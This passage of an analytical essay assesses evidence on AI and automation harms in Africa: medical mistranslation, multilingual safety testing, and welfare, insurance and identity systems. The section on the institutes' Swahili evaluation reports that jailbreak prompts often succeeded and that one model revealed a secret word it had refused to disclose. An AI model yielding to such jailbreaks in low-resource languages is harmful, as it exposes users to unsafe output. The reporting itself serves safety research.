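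In 2023, *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* compared Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and a system called Lesan on extracts from 806 articles about the arts, business, politics and science, and found that mistranslation and omission were the most frequent faults. Nigatu and colleagues later added a physician's assessment of how much damage such faults could do in a clinic.

They also tried to improve the results without changing Google Translate, either by having another model, Llama 4 Maverick, reword the English first or by translating through Arabic. Both methods produced more translations without errors, and going through Arabic cut the share of high-risk Tigrinya discharge notes by 6.8 percentage points. But the rewording sometimes added facts. It changed "stump" to "remaining part of your hand", although the original had not said which limb it was. With either method, Google Translate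 still translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, apparently because it had no Tigrinya word for antibiotics.

The study strongly supports Orembo's view that language failures can endanger lives. It is weaker evidence about frontier testing, because it examined Google Translate, a translation service, rather than a frontier model that had passed a safety evaluation. A short trial in the paper's appendix is more relevant because it used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Nigatu and colleagues gave it a few sentences and decided not to use it because its translations were so poor. In Amharic it turned "antivenoms" into "poisonous medicines" and produced words that don't exist.

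### The institutes' test in Swahili

Orembo writes that such languages are "seldom included" in frontier testing, but the safety institutes had tested one major African language, Swahili, well before her essay. In February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) described a joint exercise in ten languages, and the full report lists Swahili among them as Kiswahili. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

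Singapore's institute led the work and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model scored every answer. People from the participating countries, including a Kenyan team for Swahili, then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

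On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. (The report does not identify which model was which.) Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result, a smaller gap than Orembo's essay might suggest. But for at least one of the models, only about half of the Swahili answers to jailbreaks were acceptable. Japanese and Korean did about as badly, so the problem is not confined to languages with little text, and in the privacy category English did worse than some of the other languages.

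The two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in Swahili within a single category, which is perhaps the most useful finding for a ministry choosing a system. The ministry's choice of model could therefore matter more than whether people use it in Swahili or English.

The Kenyan team's notes describe how the safeguards failed. One answer gave some of the steps for an illegal act before mentioning that it was illegal. In another case, a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Some answers to Swahili questions came back in English, and others repeated the question or answered a different one. The automatic scoring also made mistakes. For example, it recorded an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal. A government that relied on automatic scoring alone could misjudge how safe a model is in its own language. However, Swahili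 was not among the six languages in which human and automatic scores differed on more than 5 per cent of answers.

Vij and colleagues present their figures as indicative. They used one run per language and few human judges, and some categories had only 100 prompts, so chance could explain a difference of a few points but not one of 31.

Most of the prompts were also translated from English, which limits what they can test. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for wrongdoing because the poem was out of copyright in Canada. By the same reasoning, a translated test could miss the mobile money scams that worry the Panel.

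Orembo should have mentioned this exercise, particularly as she credits Kenya for joining the network. Her word "seldom" is still fair, because the ten languages did not include Amharic, Tigrinya, Hausa, Yoruba or Zulu, none of the five categories covered medical advice, and neither model was at the frontier when the results came out. Kenya also took part in a later joint exercise on AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) split that exercise into two parts, one on leaks of sensitive information and fraud and the other on cybersecurity. Those subjects are again closer to the institutes' usual concerns than to a clinic's.

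### How an average can hide a language

Even a test that includes an African language can conceal what happens in it. Take an invented example, in which a developer runs 10,000 test items, 95 per cent of them in English and 5 per cent in another language. The model gives unsafe answers to 1 per cent of the English items and 20 per cent of the others:

- **English:** 9,500 items, of which 95 get an unsafe answer.
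- **The other language:** 500 items, of which 100 get an unsafe answer.
- **Overall:** 195 unsafe answers out of 10,000, or 1.95 per cent.

If the developer's limit is 2 per cent, the model passes, although one in five answers in the second language is unsafe. That language makes up a twentieth of the test but accounts for more than half of all the unsafe answers. If the developer then halves the rate of unsafe answers in English and does nothing about the other language, the overall figure falls to about 1.5 per cent, and the model appears to have become safer for everyone. In a country where 80 per cent of the questions are in the second language, the original model would give unsafe answers 16.2 per cent of the time.

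Fixing this takes little extra work, because testers already have the models' answers and only need to report them separately for each language. Vij and colleagues did this and also separated the results by type of harm. Without the breakdown by harm, the Swahili results would have looked tolerable overall, and the models' poor handling of jailbreaks would have gone unnoticed.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

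According to the Panel, recent studies show that the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages persists and is not narrowing. The United Nations report cites three sources for this. Judging by their titles, two are surveys of research on bias and the third is a list of research questions for the Global South. Measuring a trend would require running the same test on successive generations of models, so the claim that the gap is not narrowing has weaker support than the claim that it exists. The Panel also cites a 2026 paper by Occhini and colleagues for the estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations they need for meaningful inclusion in AI systems.

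There is some evidence of progress in medical translation. In *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) tested models on professionally translated health material that web crawlers could not collect, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Language models consistently did better than older systems built for translation. Across nine low-resource languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.79 points higher than one of the strongest older systems on ChrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a professional one.

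That is a real improvement, but ChrF is a poor measure of danger. If a translation gets a long paragraph right except for the word "antibiotics", its score drops only slightly, though the error may seriously harm a patient. An average over nine languages also may not hold for any one of them.

If error rates in translation into Spanish and Tigrinya fall by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, but fewer Tigrinya speakers receive a dangerous instruction. People concerned with fairness have reason to track the gap, but a hospital deciding whether to use a system needs to know the error rate in its patients' language.

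The published error rates do not show whether a current model is safe, because GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are all well behind the best models of late 2026. Current models may have learned the Tigrinya word for antibiotics, for example. A hospital would have to check, but a first check need not be expensive, since the pilot study by Nigatu and colleagues found life-threatening errors with 50 sentences and two native speakers per language. Finding no errors would be less informative, because even if none of 50 randomly chosen sentences contains a dangerous error, the true rate could still be almost 6 per cent. To rely on the system, the hospital would need to test a much larger sample.

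### Clinics in Kenya and Rwanda

African health workers are already using language models, with some encouraging results. The Panel credits clinical AI support, provided in English, with better outcomes in Kenya. Its source is a 2026 study of primary healthcare whose first author, Bilal Mateen, is also on the Panel. The Panel says community health workers in Rwanda responded positively to an application that gave clinical advice and translated into and from Kinyarwanda.

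The Kenyan result is the stronger of the two because it concerns outcomes. A health worker may like an application without being able to tell when its advice is wrong, especially if the Kinyarwanda is fluent. But the Kenyan study cannot show that the same system would work in Swahili or Luo. Using English may even have helped. A clinician who reads advice in English can judge it and then explain it to the patient in whatever language they share, so the model does not have to do the translation that went so wrong in Tigrinya.

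In both countries a health worker stood between the model and the patient, which is much safer than giving a patient machine-translated instructions to take home. A government could therefore reasonably approve a model for clinicians who work in English but forbid its use for writing discharge notes in Tigrinya. The Panel similarly considers AI systems unready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned.

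A ban also has drawbacks, because human interpreters are scarce for low-resource languages and for some patients the alternative to a bad translation is no explanation at all. The study by Nigatu and colleagues can show that Google Translate is dangerous, but it did not compare the tool with what patients would otherwise have had, so it cannot establish when a clinic would be better off without it.

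### What better tests would catch

Better model tests would catch many of these failures. A bilingual clinician can easily find a mistake that recurs every time, such as the one with antibiotics. Developers could then try collecting translations of medical terms and adding them to the training data, as Nigatu and colleagues suggest. Testers can look for missing negatives and wrong units in the same way. The Swahili jailbreaks are an even clearer case, since the institutes have already found them with an ordinary model test. The institutes can meet Orembo's complaint about all of these within the existing system if they add languages and medical tasks and publish the results for each one.

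The tests would have to resemble the intended use. A system that translates public health leaflets well enough may still be unsafe for discharge notes, as the difference in life-threatening Amharic errors suggests. Testing one sentence at a time, as Nigatu and colleagues did, can also miss mistakes that build up over a long document.

Testing the model alone cannot show whether people will notice and report the errors that remain. That depends on whether the clinic has a bilingual nurse, or at least a doctor who translates the text back into English before giving it to the patient. Earlier research found that translating it back can help physicians spot critical mistakes. It also depends on whether a patient puzzled by an instruction to take insecticide has anyone to ask, and whether the clinic tells the developer about the mistake. To find out, testers would have to study the model in the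 clinic, with the staff and patients who will use it. Language tests would also miss a system that wrongly refuses someone a loan or a benefit, because the refusal could be written in correct Swahili.

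## Harm from credit scoring, digital identity and automated welfare

Orembo gives no cases of harm from credit scoring, digital identity or automated welfare, but courts, researchers and journalists have documented several. The most fully documented case is South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults with almost no income. Its automated checks excluded people who qualified, and in January 2025 a High Court judge declared the main rules unconstitutional. The checks were so simple that it is debatable whether they count as AI.

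### South Africa's relief grant

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for unemployed people aged 18 to 59. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares each application with government records on identity, tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. It also asks the banks how much money reached the applicant's account that month. SASSA refuses anyone who received more than R624, and it repeats the check every month.

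In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa found both checks unreliable. People stayed on the government databases after they had lost a job or finished studying, and SASSA did not ask why they were listed. The bank check treated every deposit as income. If a woman with no earnings received R700 from her brother to pay for a funeral, the system would record her as having too much income for the grant. When the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed.

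Nobody has an exact count of the people wrongly refused. In their court case, the think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants relied on an October 2021 report by university researchers and a team from the National Treasury. The report estimated that the system was rejecting 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, because its employment data were one to two years old. That estimate predates the 2022 rules, so it doesn't measure the present system. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in August 2026 the two groups put the database error rate at 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of appeals by applicants failed. These are one side's figures, though the state has accepted that the databases are unreliable.

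Other numbers in the case are larger but harder to interpret. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the April 2022 rules took effect, but the rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so some of the people who lost the grant no longer qualified under them. A later settlement raised the limit to R624. The government estimated that 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the limit, and about 8.5 million were receiving the grant in August 2026. The difference includes people who never applied, some because they had no smartphone. In addition, 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants were not being paid each month.

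Applicants could appeal to a tribunal within 90 days, again only online, but the regulations barred any evidence they had not supplied with their original application. A woman whom the database wrongly listed as employed therefore could not submit a letter proving she had lost her job. The government conceded in court that this rule made the appeal too narrow.

Judge Leonard Twala went much further. He ruled that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, and he struck down the database and bank checks. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal. He also found that the government was using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports.

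The government appealed, telling the Supreme Court of Appeal that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). SASSA's lawyer added that about 15 million people were on the system and that having officials process them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the records corrected.

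Scale is a good reason to automate the first check, but a much weaker reason to refuse evidence from the minority who dispute the result. The cost estimate depends mostly on how far the government would have to raise the grant and the income limit. Correcting mistakes under the existing limit would presumably cost far less.

The appeal court reserved judgment on 25 August 2026 and had still not ruled three months later, 22 months after the claimants won their sweeping judgment. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the delay has also held up a permanent income support policy, and that the government has extended the grant until March 2028.

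Most of the fault lay in the regulations and SASSA's outdated records. A tester who examined only the software would have found that it correctly compared deposits with R624.

### Kenya's health insurance formula

In Kenya, part of the problem was the formula for estimating people's incomes. The Social Health Authority, which replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024, charges informal workers 2.75 per cent of their income. More than 80 per cent of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector and few of them have payslips, so the Authority has to estimate what they earn. It asks them, through an online form or a health worker's home visit, what their roof is made of, whether their toilet flushes and whether they own a bicycle.

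Economists call this a proxy means test, and two World Bank researchers helped to formalise the method in the 1990s. Statisticians start with a survey of what households own and consume. They use linear regression to weight each characteristic, then add up the weights to predict consumption for households outside the survey. Kenya's version has 43 variables, with separate weights for urban and rural homes, and draws on a 2021 survey of 17,000 households.

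Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, rebuilt the formula with Africa Uncensored and *The Guardian*. The Authority disclosed the variables only after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to answer the reporters' request, but withheld the weights. So the reporters estimated the weights from 80 per cent of the surveyed households and tested the result on the other 20 per cent.

Their version overestimated the consumption of 80 per cent of the poorest households and estimated it correctly for 16 per cent. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60 per cent of the richest. Of the poorest two fifths of households, it rated 39 per cent as better off than they were. It was more likely to misjudge poor families that had electricity, lived in a richer county or consisted mostly of women, because such households were usually not poor in the data used to build the formula.

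A regression that has imperfect information will always do something like this, because its predictions cluster around the average. The rural formula explained 46 per cent of the variation in consumption, which the model measures on a logarithmic scale. Take an invented rural household that consumes 20,000 shillings a month where the typical figure is 40,000. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the formula will on average pick up only 46 per cent of that gap on the logarithmic scale:

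- **Predicted consumption:** 40,000 × 0.5^0.46, or about 29,100 shillings.
- **Correct premium:** 2.75 per cent of 20,000, or 550 shillings.
- **Premium charged:** 2.75 per cent of 29,100, or about 800 shillings.

The household pays 45 per cent too much even though the arithmetic is correct. Errors in individual cases can be much larger. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County said in the survey that they sometimes skipped meals, but they had a radio and a covered toilet, and he had done a year of vocational school. The reconstructed formula would charge them more than two and a half times what they should pay.

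The team building the system knew about the problem. David Khaoya, who worked on it early on, told Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues that the government chose to assess the wealthy accurately even if that meant overcharging the poor. He said a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up", whereas a poor person has a reason to contest a high one. This leaves the poorest people in the country to correct the formula's errors without knowing its weights, which the Authority did not give even to the reporters.

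Consultants from IDinsight, whom the Authority had hired to evaluate the tool, warned just before the launch that it was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They also considered the survey out of date after several years of economic shocks. They suggested sorting households into broad income groups first and then into narrower bands. They reported that their adjustments made predictions for low-income households 7 per cent more accurate. When the reporters tried the same changes, the share of low-income households in the right band fell from 54 to 47 per cent. Both versions overestimated the incomes of nearly half of these households.

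The reconstruction may differ from the real system, because the Authority could have cleaned the data or adjusted the results without disclosing it. The reconstruction also measures predictions rather than actual bills. The Authority replied to the investigation that the tool is equitable and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*).

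These errors do not by themselves show that the poor are worse off than before. The old fund charged informal workers the same flat fee whatever they earned, though they could choose not to join, and some studies have found that proxy tests identify poor households better than communities do. The law now provides for the state to pay the premiums of the poorest, but officials use proxy means testing to identify them too, according to KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024). A family whose income is overestimated may therefore be charged too much and also be denied the subsidy.

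President William Ruto said in November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered, against about 8 million under the old fund in 2022. He gave the example of a small-scale farmer who paid 840 shillings a month and whose 966,000-shilling kidney transplant the scheme covered in full, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* reports that far fewer people pay. Some of the others may be children or other dependants, so the gap doesn't show how many people the formula priced out. In The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), a health worker named as Grace describes critically ill people who went without treatment because they could not pay what the system charged. Her account shows that the harm can be serious, but it can't establish how common it is.

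In June 2026, a Kenyan judge moved a constitutional petition challenging the Authority to the Milimani division in Nairobi because similar matters were already pending there, according to Capital News' *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division* (2026). The formula had been in use for 20 months by then.

This case complicates the claim that Africa mainly lacks safety evidence, because the evidence existed but no one had the power to stop the tool's launch. The consultants tested the tool on Kenyan data, found the flaw and reported it before anyone received a bill, but the government launched it anyway.

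### Loans and identity cards

Credit scoring is harder to judge, because it has also brought loans to people whom banks used to ignore. Kenya's digital lenders use mobile-money and phone records, which a market trader has even if she has no payslip. The economists Prashant Bharadwaj, William Jack and Tavneet Suri studied M-Shwari, one of the most popular of these services, by comparing people with credit scores just above and just below the loan cut-off. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to forgo spending on things like food or medicine after a shock such as an illness. This result gives some idea of how a refusal can harm a household, though it doesn't show that the people below the cut-off were wrongly refused.

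Kenyan regulators have concentrated on what happens to borrowers after they get a loan. In April 2020 the central bank barred unregulated digital lenders from reporting borrowers to credit bureaus and stopped people from being blacklisted over debts below 1,000 shillings. A 2021 law gave the bank the power to license digital lenders. These measures probably kept many informal workers from losing access to credit over small debts. They don't show how many creditworthy people lenders reject because of their scores, so Orembo's example of quiet exclusion remains plausible but unmeasured. Rejected applicants may be unable to find out why. South Africa's data protection law, for instance, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person but gives no explicit right to an explanation.

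Digital identity schemes usually cause harm by making one card a condition for getting other services. In 2019, Kenya began registering its population for the Huduma Namba, a single number for public services. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long had trouble obtaining identity papers, challenged the scheme in court with other groups. In January 2020 the High Court acknowledged that people without documents risked exclusion, prohibited the collection of DNA and location data, and allowed the scheme to continue only under a proper legal framework. In October 2021 the court declared the rollout of the cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The government later replaced the scheme with the Maisha Namba, which courts suspended before it was allowed to resume.

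The Kenyan courts intervened, mainly over data protection and missing legal safeguards, before the new number could become compulsory everywhere. In Uganda, people already needed a national identity card for health care and for a cash grant for the elderly. Researchers from New York University and two Ugandan organisations estimated in 2021 that as many as a third of adults did not have one. Some older people had cards with the wrong date of birth, which made them appear too young for the grant. The organisations sued the government in 2022. A clerk with a paper register could have made the same mistake, but the card spread it to every service that relied on the register.

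### What an appeal is worth

The cases differ most in what happens after a mistake. In a hypothetical example, two countries each use the same system on a million applicants, and in each it wrongly refuses 4 per cent of them, or 40,000 people. Appeals correct 80 per cent of the errors in the first country and 5 per cent in the second, which leaves 8,000 people wrongly refused in the first and 38,000 in the second.

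| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 32,000 | 2,000 |
| Still wrongly refused | 8,000 | 38,000 |

A test of the software would give the same result in both countries, although almost five times as many people remain wrongly refused in the second. This is the strongest version of Orembo's point about courts and regulators. If the second country's engineers halved the error rate, 19,000 people would still be without help. To match the first country's 8,000 through better software alone, they would have to cut the rate from 4 per cent to about 0.84 per cent.

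The share of errors that appeals correct depends on how many people appeal and how many of them win. A correction rate of 5 per cent could mean that half of those wrongly refused appeal and a tenth of the appeals succeed. South Africa's rule against new evidence would keep the success rate low. Online-only applications probably reduce the share who appeal, since a person who struggled with the form will struggle with the appeal too. The correction rate also leaves out people who never managed to apply and the time an appeal takes, which matters to someone who needs the money for food this month.

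### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has independent courts, a free press and a well-funded data protection authority, yet its tax office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, in many cases for years. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims officials should examine, and having a nationality other than Dutch raised a person's risk score. Officials stopped payments and demanded the whole benefit back over small errors such as a missing signature, and many families fell deeply into debt.

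The model was only part of the cause. Officials also singled out parents by investigating whole childcare agencies. The harshest element was an interpretation of the law under which a parent who had made a minor mistake lost the entire benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019, so before then a parent could lose even with a lawyer, a fair hearing and a reasoned judgment.

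Dutch institutions failed to prevent the harm, but they eventually responded on a larger scale than South African claimants have seen so far. Journalists and members of parliament forced disclosure of the facts, a parliamentary inquiry condemned both the tax office and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, and the state offered victims at least €30,000 each. This response was very expensive and repaired some of the harm.

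Australia also failed to prevent such harm, despite having good advice. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Technology without borders*, an official council made recommendations on automated decisions in 2004, based on values including transparency, fairness and access to review. About a decade later the government began its "robodebt" scheme, which used an even simpler formula than Kenya's. It assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, and it sent welfare debts to hundreds of thousands of people whose earnings had varied from one fortnight to the next. In 2019 the government admitted in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

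These failures suggest that Orembo is right to look beyond the model but should focus more on particular institutions than on whole countries. South Africa had both a High Court willing to strike down the rules and a grant tribunal that could not consider new documents, and the tribunal matters more to a refused applicant who can't afford a lawyer.

### Whether these are AI harms

The Global Center on AI Governance, whose researchers helped to write *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, thinks the South African grant case is about AI. The appeal court admitted the Center as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers expertise. Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* describes the case as one about "algorithms, artificial intelligence and automated decision-making". Mark Gaffley, a director of the Center, argues more carefully in allAfrica's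 *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) that many AI systems that make decisions will contain automated processes like the one in this case, so the same risks could appear wherever governments use AI.

That is a good reason for people who work on AI to study the case, but comparing a bank deposit with R624 is not AI. Twala described the bank check as "fully automated" and based his ruling on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. He did not need to decide what counts as AI, and a narrower legal rule about AI might have let SASSA argue that the rule did not cover its checks.

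It is more reasonable to call Kenya's insurance formula AI, because its weights were estimated from data. Lighthouse Reports correctly calls linear regression a simple form of machine learning, though statisticians used it long before the term AI existed. The table classifies the other cases by the same test.

| Case | What made or guided the decision | Was it AI? | Main cause of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
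| South African grant | Database match and a deposit limit | No, in the ordinary sense | Regulations and outdated records |
| Kenyan health insurance | Linear regression | Yes, in a broad sense | The model, old data and the decision to launch |
| Kenyan digital loans | Scores from phone and payment records | Depends on the lender | Unclear, because wrongful refusals are uncounted |
| Huduma Namba | A population register | No | Law: registration began before adequate safeguards |
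| Ugandan identity card | A compulsory card and its register | No | Law and registration errors |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A self-learning risk score, then officials | Partly | Law and officials, with a discriminatory model |

Frontier safety evaluations would not have caught any of these failures, because none of the systems was a frontier model. It would therefore be unfair to blame the safety institutes for missing them, and adding African languages or welfare questions to their tests would not have helped the people affected. Frontier evaluations could become relevant if a ministry used a general-purpose model to read applications or draft refusals, but the income limit and the rules of appeal would still determine much of the outcome.

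The cases partly support the view that existing law should deal with such harms, since the South African and Kenyan judges relied on constitutional and data protection law. But the law worked best in the Huduma Namba case, where judges could stop the cards before people depended on them. In the South African grant case, millions of people were already in the system, and they were left waiting even after a clear victory in court.

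## Who should produce safety evidence for Africa

In the South African grant case and the Kenyan insurance case, someone had measured the errors and could present figures to a judge or a ministry. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute for the many systems that nobody in Africa has measured. It would work through the African Union (AU), pool the continent's few specialists, and build on two existing AU policies, the Data Policy Framework of 2022 and the Continental AI Strategy of 2024.

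She wants civil society groups to be integral to the arrangement because they work directly with communities and often see harms long before they appear in official records. She also wants international benchmarks to include African languages and settings, and scientific assessments to use African researchers' findings. The Dialogue's next session is in May 2027. She expects its secretariat to rely on background work by others until then, so African evidence prepared in the meantime could influence the Dialogue.

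### One institute or 54

Orembo favours a single body because African countries differ so much in institutions, infrastructure and regulation that she thinks few could copy a sophisticated testing institute. Even South Africa, one of the five African countries with meaningful activity on AI safety, is moving slowly. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the country's redrafted national AI policy should reach the cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised, and that the public can comment only after that.

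Equipment is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of trained people. Ireri and colleagues give an upper figure of $300,000 for second-hand hardware, and at that price machines for all 54 countries would cost about $16 million. If each country's institute needed 20 evaluators, the continent would need 1,080. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at a panel in February 2026 that most African governments lack the technical talent to carry out an AI policy, and he told them to "stop competing".

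Pooling research saves the most work when one result is useful in many countries. A Swahili test of a chatbot helps Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, while a study of how Kenya's health insurer handles complaints helps only Kenya. By Orembo's own account, deployment risk depends on local institutions, so it is the hardest risk for a single office to study for every country. A regional institute would therefore need people in each country. It could design the methods and run the language tests centrally, while universities and civil society groups did the fieldwork.

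The AU also answers to governments, and governments run many of the systems that most need testing. Orembo has criticised African states for both regulating and deploying AI. An institute that needed a ministry's permission to publish would be little help to people that ministry had wrongly refused, so its founding rules would have to protect its independence, which her essay does not discuss.

Some governments are acting ahead of the AU. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). A month later, six francophone West African countries adopted a shared AI governance framework in an initiative led by Niyel, an advocacy organisation (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). Six neighbouring countries that share an official language could agree on a testing programme more easily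 than 54 countries, though they would have fewer specialists to draw on.

### What Kenya has gained from the network

Kenya has already tried the main alternative, joining the safety institutes' international network. The clearest result is the Swahili part of the joint language test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders of that exercise and Kenya among the contributors. To take part, Kenya needed people who could judge the answers in Swahili, but not an institute of its own or an unreleased model.

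The results also reached AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief warns that safety training can weaken in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. But its subject is cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a clinic would learn little from it about mistranslated prescriptions. The industry has so far treated the African evidence as a warning about model risk.

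Membership may also have helped Kenya diplomatically. In September 2026 it was working on an AI safety declaration with countries including Australia and Britain, both network members, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Thigo linked the effort to talks between the Kenyan and French presidents that covered protecting children, for whom Guterres proposed special tests.

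### Kenya's sandbox and Eswatini's centre

The sandbox run by Kenya's Communications Authority is less specialised than Orembo suggests in describing it as a way to supervise emerging AI applications. When the Authority invited applications in July 2026, AI in information and communications was one of nine eligible fields, alongside others such as 5G networks and digital broadcasting, according to Dawan Africa's *CA opens regulatory sandbox for tech innovators* (2026). *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox* (Kamau, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Nairobi that April were still urging Kenya to set up a 90-day sandbox specifically for AI.

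The existing scheme is also very small. Datasphere Initiative's *Kenya's ICT Sandbox* reports that the scheme had received three applications since it began in 2023. The Authority had accepted one and was considering the other two. A trial lasts six to 12 months. Applying is free, and the Authority can waive some rules during a trial.

Companies enter the sandbox voluntarily and must intend to sell the product in Kenya afterwards, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Eligibility Requirements*. This suits a start-up that wants a regulator's advice, but it is much less likely to reveal a harmful system, because a lender that suspects its scoring program turns away creditworthy traders has no reason to volunteer it. The sandbox is for communications products, so a ministry's welfare software would seem to fall outside it.

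In the newest venture, Eswatini's standards authority and a company called AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. They propose a laboratory that would assess AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. John Kamara, AICE Africa's chief executive, said the aim, which is very close to Orembo's, was to reduce reliance on outside institutions for evaluating AI used on the continent.

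The laboratory does not exist yet. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre will start with the standards authority's operations, including an AI platform for its certification and inspection work, and only later offer training and services to others. Certification must wait until the partners find validated methods, qualified staff and a suitable form of accreditation. The report gives no budget or staff numbers. The next scheduled event is a summit in July 2027, two months after the Dialogue meets in New York.

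ISO/IEC 42001, one of the standards the centre plans to use, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor who applies such a standard examines procedures as well as software, and could ask a welfare agency how it handles complaints. That is more promising for Orembo's purposes than another laboratory for testing chatbots, though an agency can have a written complaints procedure that almost never helps anyone.

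### Evidence through the Panel

The Global Center on AI Governance made a different proposal to the UN before Geneva, through its African Observatory on Responsible AI. It asked the Dialogue to set up region-by-region reviews of the evidence on how people use and perceive AI, what access and capabilities they have, and how systems are tested. It considered the Panel well placed to lead these reviews. The Center is open to a purpose-built African body but would generally rather strengthen and connect existing ones, such as the AU's development agency and Smart Africa, an alliance that works with governments on digital policy.

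The Observatory's reason is that African AI initiatives often start from nothing, grow, run out of money and collapse, after which the next one repeats the cycle. A new safety institute could easily fail the same way, and Orembo does not estimate what hers would cost or say who would fund it. The Observatory also says that continental frameworks lack clear, enforceable mandates. Orembo plans to build on two of them, but an institute founded on voluntary policies would have no power to make anyone cooperate.

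The Panel runs no tests of its own, so someone else would have to fill any gaps that a regional review found. It has members who know African research. Some come from the network around AI for Development (AI4D), a British and Canadian funding programme, according to AI4D (2026).

The same programme funds the organisation that most resembles Orembo's institute so far, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center lead the Hub, which has a multi-year grant. In the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), the Hub describes working with community organisations to build registers of AI harms to women and girls, an early version of the civil society reporting Orembo wants. British development money therefore supports some African safety research, although the British minister in Geneva presented development and safety as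 separate work. The research could stop if the two foreign governments that fund it changed their priorities.

| Route | Results so far | Cost and staff | Access to models | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU safety institute | Proposal only | Orembo gives no estimate | Would have to negotiate | None unless states grant it |
| International network | Joint tests, one including Swahili | A national team for each exercise | No right to models other members are testing | None |
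| Kenya's sandbox | One applicant accepted | Free to enter; run by an existing regulator | Products that companies volunteer | Can supervise trials and waive rules |
| Eswatini centre | Launched; laboratory proposed | No figures in the launch report | Would depend on clients | None yet; may certify later |
| UN Panel | Preliminary report | 40 members, no testing staff | Relies on published research | None |

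The five routes can work together. Kenya can supply Swahili speakers to the network while the Hub records harms and the Panel reviews both sets of findings. But none of the routes can force a ministry or a bank to hand over its data.

### Access before release

Safety institutes need companies' permission to examine unreleased models. An African institute could offer something in return, since companies want African customers. Thigo told the February panel that African countries are among the biggest users of systems such as ChatGPT, and suggested that governments use companies' interest in their markets to demand safety benchmarks and audits when buying AI. Many governments would struggle in such negotiations; by his account, some officials think AI and ChatGPT are the same thing.

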